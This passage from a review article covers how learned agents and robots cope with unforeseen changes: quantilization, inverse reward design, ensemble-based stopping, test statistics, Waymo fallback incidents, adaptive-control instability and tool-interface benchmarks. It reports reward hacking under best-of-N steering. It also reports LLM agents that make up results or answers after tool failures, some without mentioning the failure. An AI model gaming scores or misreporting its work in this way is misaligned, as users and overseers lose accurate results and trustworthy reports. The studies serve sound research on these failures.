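Suppose human couriers cross a weak floor on one in 10,000 deliveries, doing 1,000 units of damage each time, so their expected damage is 0.1 per delivery. If a simulator omits the weak floor and wrongly ranks this route first, an optimizer takes it every time and does 1,000 units of damage per delivery. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top-ranked 10% of the couriers' routes, so it takes this route once in 1,000 deliveries, for an expected damage of 1. With q = 0.01, the expected damage is 10. Both settings limit the damage even if the designers don't know that the floor is weak.

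However, the bound is relative to what D would do in the environment where the agent now works. If a flood makes the couriers' usual routes 50 times as dangerous, the bound rises 50-fold too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) finds quantilizing appealing in some ways but asks where trusted distributions are supposed to come from.

Long tasks create another difficulty. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes separately at each step with q = 0.1, each action can become ten times as likely as under D, so a harmful sequence of three actions can become 1,000 times as likely. Carey avoids this multiplication by treating a whole policy as a single action.

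The bound also assumes that the score leaves out harms but no large benefits. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that a teacher may forget to penalize some failures, but should remember to penalize mistakes they often make. Suppose instead that 1% of human choices do unrecorded harm of 100 and another 1% do unrecorded good of 100. The two cancel out in D. If the score favours the harmful choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can lose all the good and multiply the harm by ten, for an average loss of 10. Carey proves that only plain imitation has a guarantee when the score can leave out unlimited good as well as unlimited harm.

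Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward without falling, but its score measured how far it leaned, so the optimizer made it lean forward and fall over. Quantilizers achieved better true results than the optimizer in all three tasks, but they rarely beat plain imitation of the human players. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation in the hopping task, while in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

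A recent robotics result supports the worry about strong optimization, but also shows that a softer rule may not help much. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robots that generate N possible actions and carry out the one with the best predicted score. As N grows, the chosen action is increasingly likely to be one whose predicted score is too high. Choosing at random with a preference for high scores helped modestly, but no single strength of preference was best for both task success and safety under every type of scoring error. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting optimization would probably reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because the limit restricts harmless plans as much as harmful ones.

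### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and penalizes grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward doesn't cover, and if it takes the reward literally, it drives straight through.

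Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, and only for the environment she wrote it for. Let w be the true reward and w̃ the written one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × the average true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training),

where β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward. Since the training environment had no lava, a reward that penalizes lava heavily and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there. Alice's choice is no evidence for either over the other, so the robot has to treat both as possible.

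The robot then plans for the worst of the rewards that remain plausible. Suppose a shortcut crosses three squares of lava, and the detour takes four extra steps that each reduce the total reward by 1. If each lava square might be worth −10, 0 or +10, the shortcut could lose 30 points to avoid losing 4, so the robot takes the detour.

A reward only ranks options against one another, so worst-case comparisons of this kind depend on where zero is set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring every option against the robot's average behaviour in training, which keeps the robot close to that behaviour when it is uncertain.

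The method was tested on grid maps where 5% of the squares were lava. It reduced how often the robot entered lava, even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because a lava square labelled "target" attracts the robot.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises, so it would steer around an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key. Their method also considers only rewards that are weighted sums of listed features. If the true reward isn't close to any such sum, the robot can't infer it.

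### Stopping when models disagree

An agent can also stop, or hand control to someone else, when conditions appear to differ from those it was trained on. One way to detect this is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points and compare their outputs. The outputs tend to be similar in situations like those in the data and to differ elsewhere, where the data did not constrain them. The agent acts on its own only when the difference is below a threshold set by the designer.

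*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) reports an Oxford group's early test of this for agents with few training environments. Some agents that performed perfectly in training still failed dangerously in new environments. The group tried two remedies in a grid world with lava. One averaged the action values of nine networks, so that a single network's mistake mattered less. The other used a classifier, called a blocker, to veto any action it rated more than 50% likely to be catastrophic. Both reduced catastrophes without lowering the share of mazes the agent solved.

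Averaging didn't significantly help in CoinRun, a platform game. OATML, the Oxford group behind the work, explains that a jump can end in lava about five steps later, and the agent can't change course in mid-air. The group suspects that averaging mixed different agents' plans from one step to the next and made the result incoherent.

Disagreement among five agents was still useful as a warning. When the agents had trained on only ten levels, it improved predictions of a catastrophe on the next step, so it could have been used to decide when a person should take over. It helped less for agents trained on more levels and for predictions ten steps ahead, which matter because a one-step warning is of little use once the agent has begun a fatal jump.

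*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) trains an ensemble of models to predict what will happen next, and uses a safety filter to steer the robot away from situations where their predictions diverge. This lets the filter respond to some dangers that nobody identified in advance.

A less demanding version needs only one policy, provided it generates its actions from random noise, as diffusion policies do. *RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws two proposals from the policy at each decision. It intervenes after two consecutive decisions in which the proposals disagree more than they do in 95% of cases on the training data. The robot then takes one corrective step towards the most similar moment in a successful demonstration, and the policy resumes control.

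The evaluation covered 10,030 simulated manipulation cases with altered conditions. The QwenPI policy's overall success rate rose from 80.2% to 84.6%. Most of the improvement came from cases where the robot started in an unusual position, where success rose from 61.0% to 82.4%. Success with a moved camera rose only from 55.7% to 59.9%. Moving the robot back towards a familiar position directly addresses an unusual starting position, but it doesn't return a moved camera to its original place.

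Models can also agree on a wrong answer. If every model trained in an office with 70 cm desks, they may all have learned to reach to 70 cm, and none will disagree at a 75 cm desk. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the example of a robot that confidently puts an object in the wrong place. The paper therefore pairs a fast detector of erratic behaviour with a slower one that checks whether the task is progressing.

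The threshold is a compromise between missed failures and false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tests a rule that raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the actions are uncertain. This rule caught 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a rule that requires only one of the two signs. The paper recommends the more sensitive one-sign rule where a failure could injure someone.

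Nobody has found a generally reliable rule for when an agent should ask for help. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 environments. Each agent had mastered its training tasks but had never worked with an expert. It then faced unfamiliar tasks and could get help from an expert, with a penalty for doing so. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a near-optimal rule that the researchers computed by training directly on the test tasks.

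### What trials can establish

Advocates of filters also argue that testing can establish little about a learned policy. If an agent fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

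If an agent completes 300 independent trials without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million trials would require about three million trials without a failure. A robot with a 0.5% chance of falling at each step in a stairwell would get through a 300-step test without falling 22% of the time.

A bound from test runs applies only to the conditions tested, in the same proportions. Three hundred runs on dry floors give no bound for wet ones. A proof about a filter covers every position and every action the policy could propose, including combinations that would never come up in a test. But the proof relies on a model of the brakes, floor and sensors, while a test uses the real ones.

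Engineers can prove that the filter keeps the robot off the stairs if the brakes stop it within 1 m, and then measure the braking distance on different floors. The 3/n limit applies to the brakes as well, but a measured distance of 0.6 m is more informative than a simple pass, and braking distance depends on far fewer things than a learned policy's behaviour does. *Physical AI* (2026) describes the resulting compromise as a general-purpose policy constrained within a narrower, validated scope.

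### When the filter or the fallback fails

Critics object that a filter can fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the policy. Suppose the robot is travelling at 2 m/s, 1.5 m from the stairs. On a dry floor it slows by 2 m/s every second and stops within 1 m, so the filter lets it continue. On a wet floor the filter still lets it continue, but the brakes work half as well, so the robot needs 2 m to stop and falls down the stairs.

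*Physical AI* lists what a filter needs besides a correct calculation: up-to-date estimates of the robot's state with justified error bounds, a corrective action that is possible, and an alternative if the calculation fails. State estimates with justified error bounds are hard to obtain from cameras. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) notes that many fallback designs assume perfect fault detection, although failures of learned perception are difficult to detect. It also rejects filters that never rely on learned perception as much too conservative for tasks that require it. The paper proposes designing the monitor and controller together and restricting normal operation so that a safe fallback is always available. For example, a drone might stay within reach of a landing site.

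Stopping is a safe fallback for a robot in a corridor but not for an aircraft. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes supervisors that bring a faulty self-driving car to a "minimal-risk condition", and warns that the logic for handing over between redundant systems can introduce new failures. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, a fallback that was reasonable for one car caused trouble when many cars used it at once.

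A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sometimes asked for confirmation first. So many asked at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed replies added to congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

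Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. He said the company couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they started having trouble.

Testing cars one at a time would not have revealed the problem. Seven thousand independent, trouble-free crossings would put an upper bound of about 0.04% on the failure rate per crossing, but the same power cut caused all the cars' requests, so they were not independent. If the staff can answer 80 requests a minute, nobody waits long when 70 arrive each minute. When 200 arrive, the queue grows by 120 cars a minute, all of them stopped in the road.

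Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. Its remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes the cars rely less on the fallback and more on the driving policy.

Storms caused similar trouble in November 2026. Several Waymo cars couldn't get through flooded streets in San Francisco and held up traffic, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, and the company paused its service. Five days later, it stopped all service in the city again, this time before the next storms arrived, according to Barmann (2026) in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Stopping the whole fleet in advance keeps cars from blocking flooded streets, but it also leaves the city without the service.

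## The case for adapting while at work

A safety filter can keep a robot off the stairs, but the robot can't learn from it how to drive on a wet floor. Supporters of a third approach want the agent to identify its environment and adjust its behaviour while it works. They argue that a fixed policy has to compromise between all the environments it might meet. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) object that domain randomization gives up performance for robustness and produces overly cautious policies. Designers who use worst-case rules accept a similar loss deliberately.

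In the motor example, x′ = 10x + bu, a controller that measures the motor's strength, b, can handle a range of motors too wide for any fixed rule.

### Estimate, then adjust

Engineers began to build such controllers in the 1950s for the autopilots of fast aircraft, which fly in widely varying conditions. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe the usual design as an inner loop that controls the system and an outer loop that adjusts the inner loop's settings. The outer loop often estimates the unknown numbers, and the inner loop then acts as if the estimates were correct, an approach called certainty equivalence.

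For the motor, the controller can calculate b = (x′ − 10x)/u after a single step and switch to the rule u = −10x/b.

Disturbances make it harder to estimate the motor's strength, b. Suppose the motor has full strength and the controller starts 1 mm from the target with u = −10, but a bump adds 1 mm during the step. The controller ends up 1 mm from the target instead of on it, estimates that b is 0.9 and adopts u = −11.1x, which makes every later deviation grow by 11% per step. If it starts 0.1 mm from the target, its command is −1, and the same bump makes the motor appear not to work at all. Small commands give little information about the motor, but large ones move the system away from its target. In 1960 the control theorist Alexander Feldbaum named this problem dual control, because the same action has to probe the system and keep it safe.

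Multiple-model control speeds up the response to a sudden change. The designer prepares several models of the motor, with strengths such as 1, 0.8 and 0.6. With x = 1 and u = −10, the models predict new distances of 0, 2 and 4 mm. If the actual distance is 1.9 mm, the controller switches to the 0.8 model and fine-tunes its estimate from there.

### Practising how to adapt

A walking robot has too many unknowns for a formula like the one for b. Kumar and colleagues used randomized simulations to train a four-legged robot to infer them, in a method they call rapid motor adaptation. The training had two phases:

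1. The simulator gave the robot's policy the facts that a real robot can't observe directly, such as friction, load and motor strength. One network compressed 17 such numbers into 8, and the policy learned by reinforcement learning to walk with their help.
2. A second network learned to predict those 8 numbers from the last half second of the robot's movements and commands. If a leg doesn't end up where the policy sent it, the difference depends on the load and the ground.

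The real robot uses only the second network's predictions, which it updates about ten times a second. These predictions can be physically wrong as long as they lead to the right action. If a heavy load and a weak motor call for the same correction, the robot needn't tell them apart. During training, the simulated robot acted on the second network's predictions even when they were poor, so the network also learned from stumbles, which it would have missed if it had only seen an expert walk well.

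The robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 70% of trials going down steps on a hiking trail and in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles, although it had never practised on stairs or on ground that sinks. However, the network that does the inferring no longer changes after training. Kumar and colleagues write that training should cover the range of situations the robot will meet. Recent movements may also contain too little information for accurate estimates, so *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) adds a further round of training in which the policy learns to walk with imperfect ones.

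Language-model agents can adapt without any change to their networks because the input to each decision includes earlier actions and their results. If a booking tool rejects a date, for example, the agent can read the error message and try another format.

### What an agent must know to adapt widely

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent with low regret across a wide enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies which facts influence which others, and with what probabilities. For example, it would show that handing out umbrellas doesn't wet the floor, even though umbrellas and wet floors often appear together.

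The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot must fit wet-floor or dry-floor tyres before entering a lobby, and earns 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. It knows the probability p that the floor is wet, but an observer doesn't. The observer tells the robot that a cleaner will wet the floor with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The chance of a wet floor is then q + (1 − q)p, and wet-floor tyres become the better choice when this passes one half. If the robot switches to them when q reaches 0.375, p must be 0.2. The observer can work out what makes the floor wet in the same way, by announcing forced changes to the weather or the number of umbrellas.

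An imperfect robot might change tyres slightly early or late. If its regret can be as high as 0.01, the observer can only place p between about 0.19 and 0.21. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, the range is 0.11 to 0.27. Richens and Everitt prove that when the regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

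The theorem assumes a very capable agent. It must have low regret after changes to any variable that affects its reward, including those it can't observe, and after random mixtures of such changes. The agent is also told what has changed, which makes its task easier, so the result also applies to an agent that does as well without being told. The best action has to depend on the environment, and the theorem allows for rare, finely balanced exceptions. Finally, the agent's decision must not affect the environment, which excludes most robots. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this last restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

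The theorem shows only that the agent's choices across all the shifts carry the same information as a causal model. It doesn't show that training will produce such an agent, or that the agent contains anything that looks like a causal model. If the training data don't contain enough information to tell cause from effect, no method can learn the difference from them without further assumptions. An agent that copes with only a few kinds of change may know much less.

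An agent may also know how its environment works without reporting it truthfully. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on behaviour alone, even if it is always correct, cannot guarantee honesty in an agent that chooses the best policy after every shift.

The theorem counts against fixed caution where the best action varies. The delivery robot that always goes slowly, for example, has a regret of 50 on a dry floor. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer learning at work to learning beforehand, since its agent gets no practice after the change.

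### Five language models in a changing maze

Agents at work usually have to notice changes for themselves. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested this with a game on a square grid. The player has to collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it, and up to 20% of those may be shown incorrectly. Some tiles follow a hidden rule. When the player has plenty of energy, using one of these tiles produces a key half the time. When energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes a hazard too.

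Hazards spread during the game, and every 25 steps the reliability of moves and the rate of energy loss can change. The player jumps to another tile every 50 steps, and its abilities change after 100 steps. The instructions include a warning that the world may change, and failed moves and other events appear in a log. Each model played 50 games on each size of grid.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
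|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

*Percentage of games won.*

No model won more than half its games on any grid. The four better models did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps and then mainly moved, although the conditions kept changing. Qwen3 used up its energy early by trying tiles with little investigation.

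These results don't show how much of the difficulty came from the changes, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report no matching set of games without any of the disturbances. The wins are also weak evidence of adaptation. GPT-5 mini's wins on the smallest grid took 23 steps on average, so many ended before the first shift, and the four better models' wins averaged fewer than 100 steps on every grid. With 50 games per result, a success rate near 40% is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so the ranking of those four is unreliable. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

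### How adaptation can destabilize a system

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable, assuming that the designer knew the form of the system's equations and lacked only some of the numbers in them. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that these controllers can fail if the real system has even a small, fast component that the equations leave out.

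In their main example, the designer models the output y by dy/dt = −y + 2u and wants it to follow a target r. The controller applies u = −ky + lr and adjusts k and l as it runs. If m is the measured output and e is its difference from the desired output, the adjustment rule is

dk/dt = m e and dl/dt = −r e.

In the designer's model, raising k makes the system respond faster and never makes it unstable. The simulated system has a lag of about 0.13 seconds that the model leaves out. With that lag, the system becomes unstable once k exceeds about 17.

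Rohrs and colleagues kept the target constant at 2 and added a small oscillation to the measurement. The oscillation appears in both m and e, so their product contains its square. The square is never negative, so k rises on average. The other gain, l, rises with k and keeps the average output near the target. The system therefore appears to have settled while k drifts towards the limit, and then the output suddenly diverges. A weaker disturbance only delays the failure. Halving the part that reaches the output makes the failure take about four times as long to occur.

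A target that oscillated at 16.1 radians per second also caused instability, even with no disturbance. At that frequency the real system responds half a cycle late, so the corrections reinforce the error. The simulation stayed stable at 8 radians per second. Since every physical system has some unmodelled dynamics and some disturbance, such as electrical hum, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that nobody could use the existing algorithms with confidence.

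### Repairs and what they require

The journal version of the paper, by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), appeared with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Johan Åström, who blamed uninformative data. When the target is constant, any pair of gains with l = k + 0.5 gives the right average output. This means k = 1 and k = 10 can't be told apart from the data, and a disturbance can push the gains along this line. A target that varies slowly and strongly enough would determine both gains. Where the designer can't choose the target, Åström suggested checking whether the data are informative and, if they aren't, adding small test movements or switching the adaptation off.

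Rohrs and colleagues agreed that informative signals help, but warned that the trade-off is delicate. The signals must be strong enough to outweigh the disturbances and slow enough not to excite the unmodelled dynamics.

Other engineers changed the adjustment rule. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare these changes to regularization in machine learning, where a penalty discourages extreme settings. One such rule stops adjusting when a known disturbance could explain the whole error. Another constantly pulls the gains back towards their starting values. A third keeps the gains within fixed limits. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a version of this third rule in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to establish robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems whose full state the controller can measure.

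In the example, a limit of k = 5 would stop the drift well before 17. But in another simulation by Rohrs and colleagues, the unmodelled part is slower and prone to oscillate, and the system becomes unstable at about k = 4.4. To choose a safe limit, the designer needs to know something about the dynamics the model leaves out, and worst-case design requires the same kind of knowledge.

### Damage before the agent has adapted

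An agent acts on wrong estimates until it has gathered enough evidence to correct them. Suppose someone has wired the motor backwards, so b is −1. The rule u = −10x then multiplies the deviation by 20 at each step, so 1 mm becomes 20 mm after one step. That step is enough to reveal the fault, but if the edge of the table is 15 mm away, it is too late. If the controller needs three steps to detect the fault, the deviation reaches 8 metres.

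Kumar and colleagues' robot adapts using its last half second of history, during which it travels about 17 cm at the top speed its training rewarded. They contrast this with an earlier method that needed four to eight minutes of walking in each new setting. A robot that can't yet walk on rocks would fall repeatedly while collecting that much data, and might break. But an agent that adapts from fewer observations is easier to mislead, as the bump misled the motor controller.

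A separate check can limit the damage. In *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, Rosa, Shamma and colleagues use one algorithm to generate a controller adaptively and another to accept or reject it based on its recent record. The second algorithm can't assess a controller this way until the controller has run.

Adaptation therefore works best when a change gives early, harmless signs, such as a battery starting to drain faster. A robot that can discover a stairwell only by falling into it needs some other protection beforehand.

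## Do agents cope with changes nobody foresaw?

Varied training and worst-case rules both start from a list of what may change, so a fair test of either has to include changes missing from the list. A worst-case guarantee does not hold outside its uncertainty set. Whether training an agent on some changes helps it cope with others is an open question.

Nobody can test an agent on a change that no one has thought of, so researchers instead train agents with some kinds of change and test them with others. Many recent experiments of this sort use language-model agents, whose tools are easy to alter, or simulated robot arms.

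### The same tasks through 32 interfaces

Liu and colleagues, whose rewritten tool definitions produced success rates from 0% to 97%, used 168 operations in their main test, on things such as thermostats, calendars and robot vacuums. They prepared 2,748 requests, each needing one to six operations. The agent succeeded on a request only if it carried out exactly the right operations with the right values. If a call didn't fit the current interface, the agent got an error message and could try again.

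The original interface has a separate tool for each operation. To set a thermostat, for instance, the agent calls one tool with a zone, a mode and a temperature. Some altered versions merge all the tools in a subject area into one, or split a tool into several, such as one for each thermostat mode. Others rename the tools, delete their descriptions or rearrange their arguments. The most demanding versions spread a single operation over several calls. In the transaction version, the agent has to open a transaction, send the zone, mode and temperature one at a time, and then confirm.

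Nine open models were tested on all 32 versions, and two commercial models on 13. Deleting descriptions or rearranging arguments changed no open model's score by more than four points. Merging each area's tools into one lowered success by a median of 19 points, but the loss varied widely by model. Qwen2.5-32B lost 1 point, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 70, and Gemma-4-12B fell from 79 to zero. The newer Qwen3.5-27B also lost only 1 point, but it lost 64 when the merged tool took its arguments in a single nested object. The scores of the commercial models, gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, each varied by 32 points across equivalent interfaces.

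Short trials of a new interface can be misleading. Qwen3-4B followed the transaction steps correctly in 97% of isolated test calls, yet completed only 28% of the real tasks with that interface. Running about a hundred real tasks per interface produced almost the same ranking as the full test. A developer can therefore check a known change with a fairly small test, but this doesn't help when a change arrives unannounced.

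### What practice repairs

Liu and colleagues then tried four ways to repair Qwen3-4B. They added a sentence to its instructions explaining how to call the tools in each version. They used constrained decoding to force its first call to fit the current definitions. They also trained it with either supervised fine-tuning on correct sequences of calls or reinforcement learning. The training used 2,000 requests, with either the original interface alone or a mixture of seven interfaces that included all four in this table.

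| Interface | Untrained | Added sentence | Constrained first call | Supervised, mixture | Reinforcement, original only | Reinforcement, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | – | 0 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| One tool per area | 36 | +28 | +29 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| Transaction | 28 | +6 | −11 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Look up operations first | 7 | +45 | +2 | +67 | +6 | +68 |

*Percentage of requests completed before training, and the change in percentage points.*

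Reinforcement learning on the mixture gave the largest gains and, unlike supervised training, didn't lower the score on the original interface. More training on the original interface alone did little to improve performance on the difficult interfaces.

To find out how far such gains extend, the researchers trained the model on seven kinds of change in a separate supervised run, then tested it on these and others. The model improved by 14.6 points on the changes it had trained on and by 8.8 points on new combinations of them. It also gained 11.2 points on a stronger version of one of the training changes, which split a numeric range into five tools instead of two. It lost 2.4 points on new kinds of change and gained only 1.2 on new ways of organizing tools by subject area.

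Combinations probably work because the agent has already practised each part. An agent that has learned to open and confirm transactions, and separately to look up a reference code before using it, can look up a code during a transaction. With a new kind of interface, the agent needs a habit that no training example demonstrated.

But it is hard to predict which changes will count as a new "kind". The new ones included splitting off every listed option into its own tool, when training had split off the options of only one argument, and merging related operations into a few tools, when training had merged all of them into one. A designer might reasonably have expected the training to cover both. Part of the shortfall has a harmless explanation: the untrained model already scored 76% with every option split off, which left little room for improvement. But looking up operations first, which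 started at 7%, was one of the two interfaces in the group that gained only 1.2 points.

Some of the study's smaller experiments were more encouraging. Supervised training on the transaction version alone raised success with merged tools from 37% to 75%, and with looked-up operations from 7% to 35%. In a reinforcement-learning run, also on transactions alone, the score with looked-up operations reached 49%. It stayed at 8% in a similar run where the software carried out badly formed calls instead of rejecting them. Rejections may teach an agent to read the current definitions instead of relying on names it remembers, which is useful with any interface. However, each result comes from only one or two runs, and reinforcement learning on transactions with a different setting reached only 20%.

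The benefits were also small outside the artificial test. On four established benchmarks with rewritten tools, the model trained by reinforcement learning on the mixture gained 3 points on average with interfaces it had seen in training and 0.3 points with interfaces it had not.

### Different training, different weaknesses

The way an agent learns affects which unexpected changes it can handle. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in a setting they call OpenAgent. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 tasks that involved looking up places and doing calculations, one by imitation of correct examples and the other by reinforcement learning. They then changed the requests, the tools, the tools' replies or the whole subject in ways that had not occurred in training.

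The copy trained by imitation relied heavily on tool names. It kept calling a familiar tool even when the tool's description now prohibited this. If a reply contained an instruction to use a different tool, the copy tended to treat the reply as a success and make up a result. The copy trained by reinforcement handled both changes better, perhaps because ignoring an error had reduced its reward during training.

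When an essential tool failed and had no substitute, the agent trained by reinforcement learning acknowledged the failure but invented an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues point out that every training task had a solution, so giving up never earned a reward. The copy trained by imitation also invented answers, but without mentioning the failure.

Both copies did badly when they had to call the tools in reverse order. In training, the agent needed the result of tool A before it could call tool B. In the test, it needed the result of B before it could call A, according to the documentation, but both copies often still called A first.

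Lv and colleagues tried to repair the imitating copy by altering 30% of its examples. Some of the altered examples had reworded tool names and descriptions. Others showed how to recover when a tool gave an unexpected reply, and a third kind ended in a refusal after a tool failed permanently. The next table shows the effect of each kind on its own.

| Altered examples | Familiar tool now forbidden | Redirected to another tool | Order reversed | Refusals when a task is impossible |
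|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Reworded tools | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| Unexpected replies | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Permanent failures | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

*The middle columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the conditions of training.*

Each kind of training example mostly repaired the weakness it resembled. Learning to recover from unexpected replies did almost nothing for refusals, even though both involve reacting to something going wrong. The exception was training on reworded tools, which removed more than half of the loss from reversing their order, although none of the examples reversed anything. A model that can't rely on familiar names has to read the documentation, which also gives the new order.

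### Learning to use the documentation

If reading the documentation is what carries over, better documentation during training should make an agent more robust. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*. A harness is the software around a language model that describes the model's tools and reports what happens when the model uses them. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, the agents did household tasks such as cleaning a knife and putting it in a drawer.

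The most basic harness gave each of the 13 tools a one-line description. An intermediate harness also listed the tools that would work at each step. The fullest also explained in detail when each tool works and how it fits with the others, and reported what the agent was carrying. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning with each harness, using only the original tools. Then they renamed the tools, merged them into five, and updated the descriptions to match.

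Success fell by 17.3 points with the fullest harness, from 86.9% to 69.6%, by 45.2 points with the intermediate harness, and by 47.8 points with the basic one. Agents trained with the intermediate and basic harnesses kept producing plausible names for tools that didn't exist, such as "GoTo". At least three quarters of their calls had an invalid format, compared with fewer than 5% with the fullest harness.

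A developer who adds the fuller harness only after training loses some of its benefit. Even when the tools stayed the same, a model trained with the basic harness and then given the fuller one did worse than a model that had the fuller one throughout, by more than 20 points in one set of runs.

This result qualifies the finding of Liu and colleagues that practice on one interface helps little with very different ones. None of Kim's agents had practised with merged tools, yet one of them kept four fifths of its success. The experiment shows that an agent can handle a change its trainers didn't foresee if someone who knows about the change updates the descriptions before the agent encounters it. However, the list of usable tools came from inside the simulator, and real software may not offer one.

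### Brittle, or just harder?

A lower score after a change doesn't prove that an agent is brittle, because the change may have made the task harder for any agent. For example, a robot may drop more cups in the dark because they are harder to see, even if it learned nothing wrong.

One way to check whether training made an altered task harder is to give the task to the same model without that training. In another of Kim and colleagues' runs, with the basic harness and a different learning algorithm, the trained model completed 2.7% of tasks with the merged tools, while the untrained model completed 13.5%. The merged tools were already hard to use, and training made them harder. Another check is whether the agent chose the right action but expressed it wrongly. When Liu and colleagues let the software carry out badly formed calls as intended, Qwen3-30B-A3B's success with merged tools rose by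 69 points, because the model had almost always chosen the right action.

A more direct test is to make the task easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Are Not Even Close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) used HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games, to test trained agents on simplified versions of the games they had learned. The agents' scores dropped sharply, while human players had no such trouble. Pong shows how this could happen. The opponent's paddle usually lines up with the ball, so an agent can learn to watch the paddle instead of the ball. If the opponent then stands still, the game is easier, but the agent can no longer use the paddle to track the ball.

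Language-model agents can show the same pattern. Lv and colleagues gave their agents a new tool that did the work of several old ones. The agent trained by reinforcement learning used the new tool, but the one trained by imitation became less accurate, even though the task now took fewer steps.

### Robot arms in altered scenes

Studies of robots now often start from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows instructions such as picking up a can of soup. The best models succeed more than 95% of the time. Most of them are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements.

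*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that models with high scores like those can still fail often when the tasks are altered. It changed seven things: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality and the layout of objects. The resulting benchmark has 10,030 tasks. A model called π0 succeeded on 94.2% of the original tasks but 53.6% of the altered ones. Its success rate was 13.8% when the camera was moved and 6.0% when the arm started in a different position. OpenVLA-OFT did best among the existing models, succeeding on 69.6% of the altered tasks.

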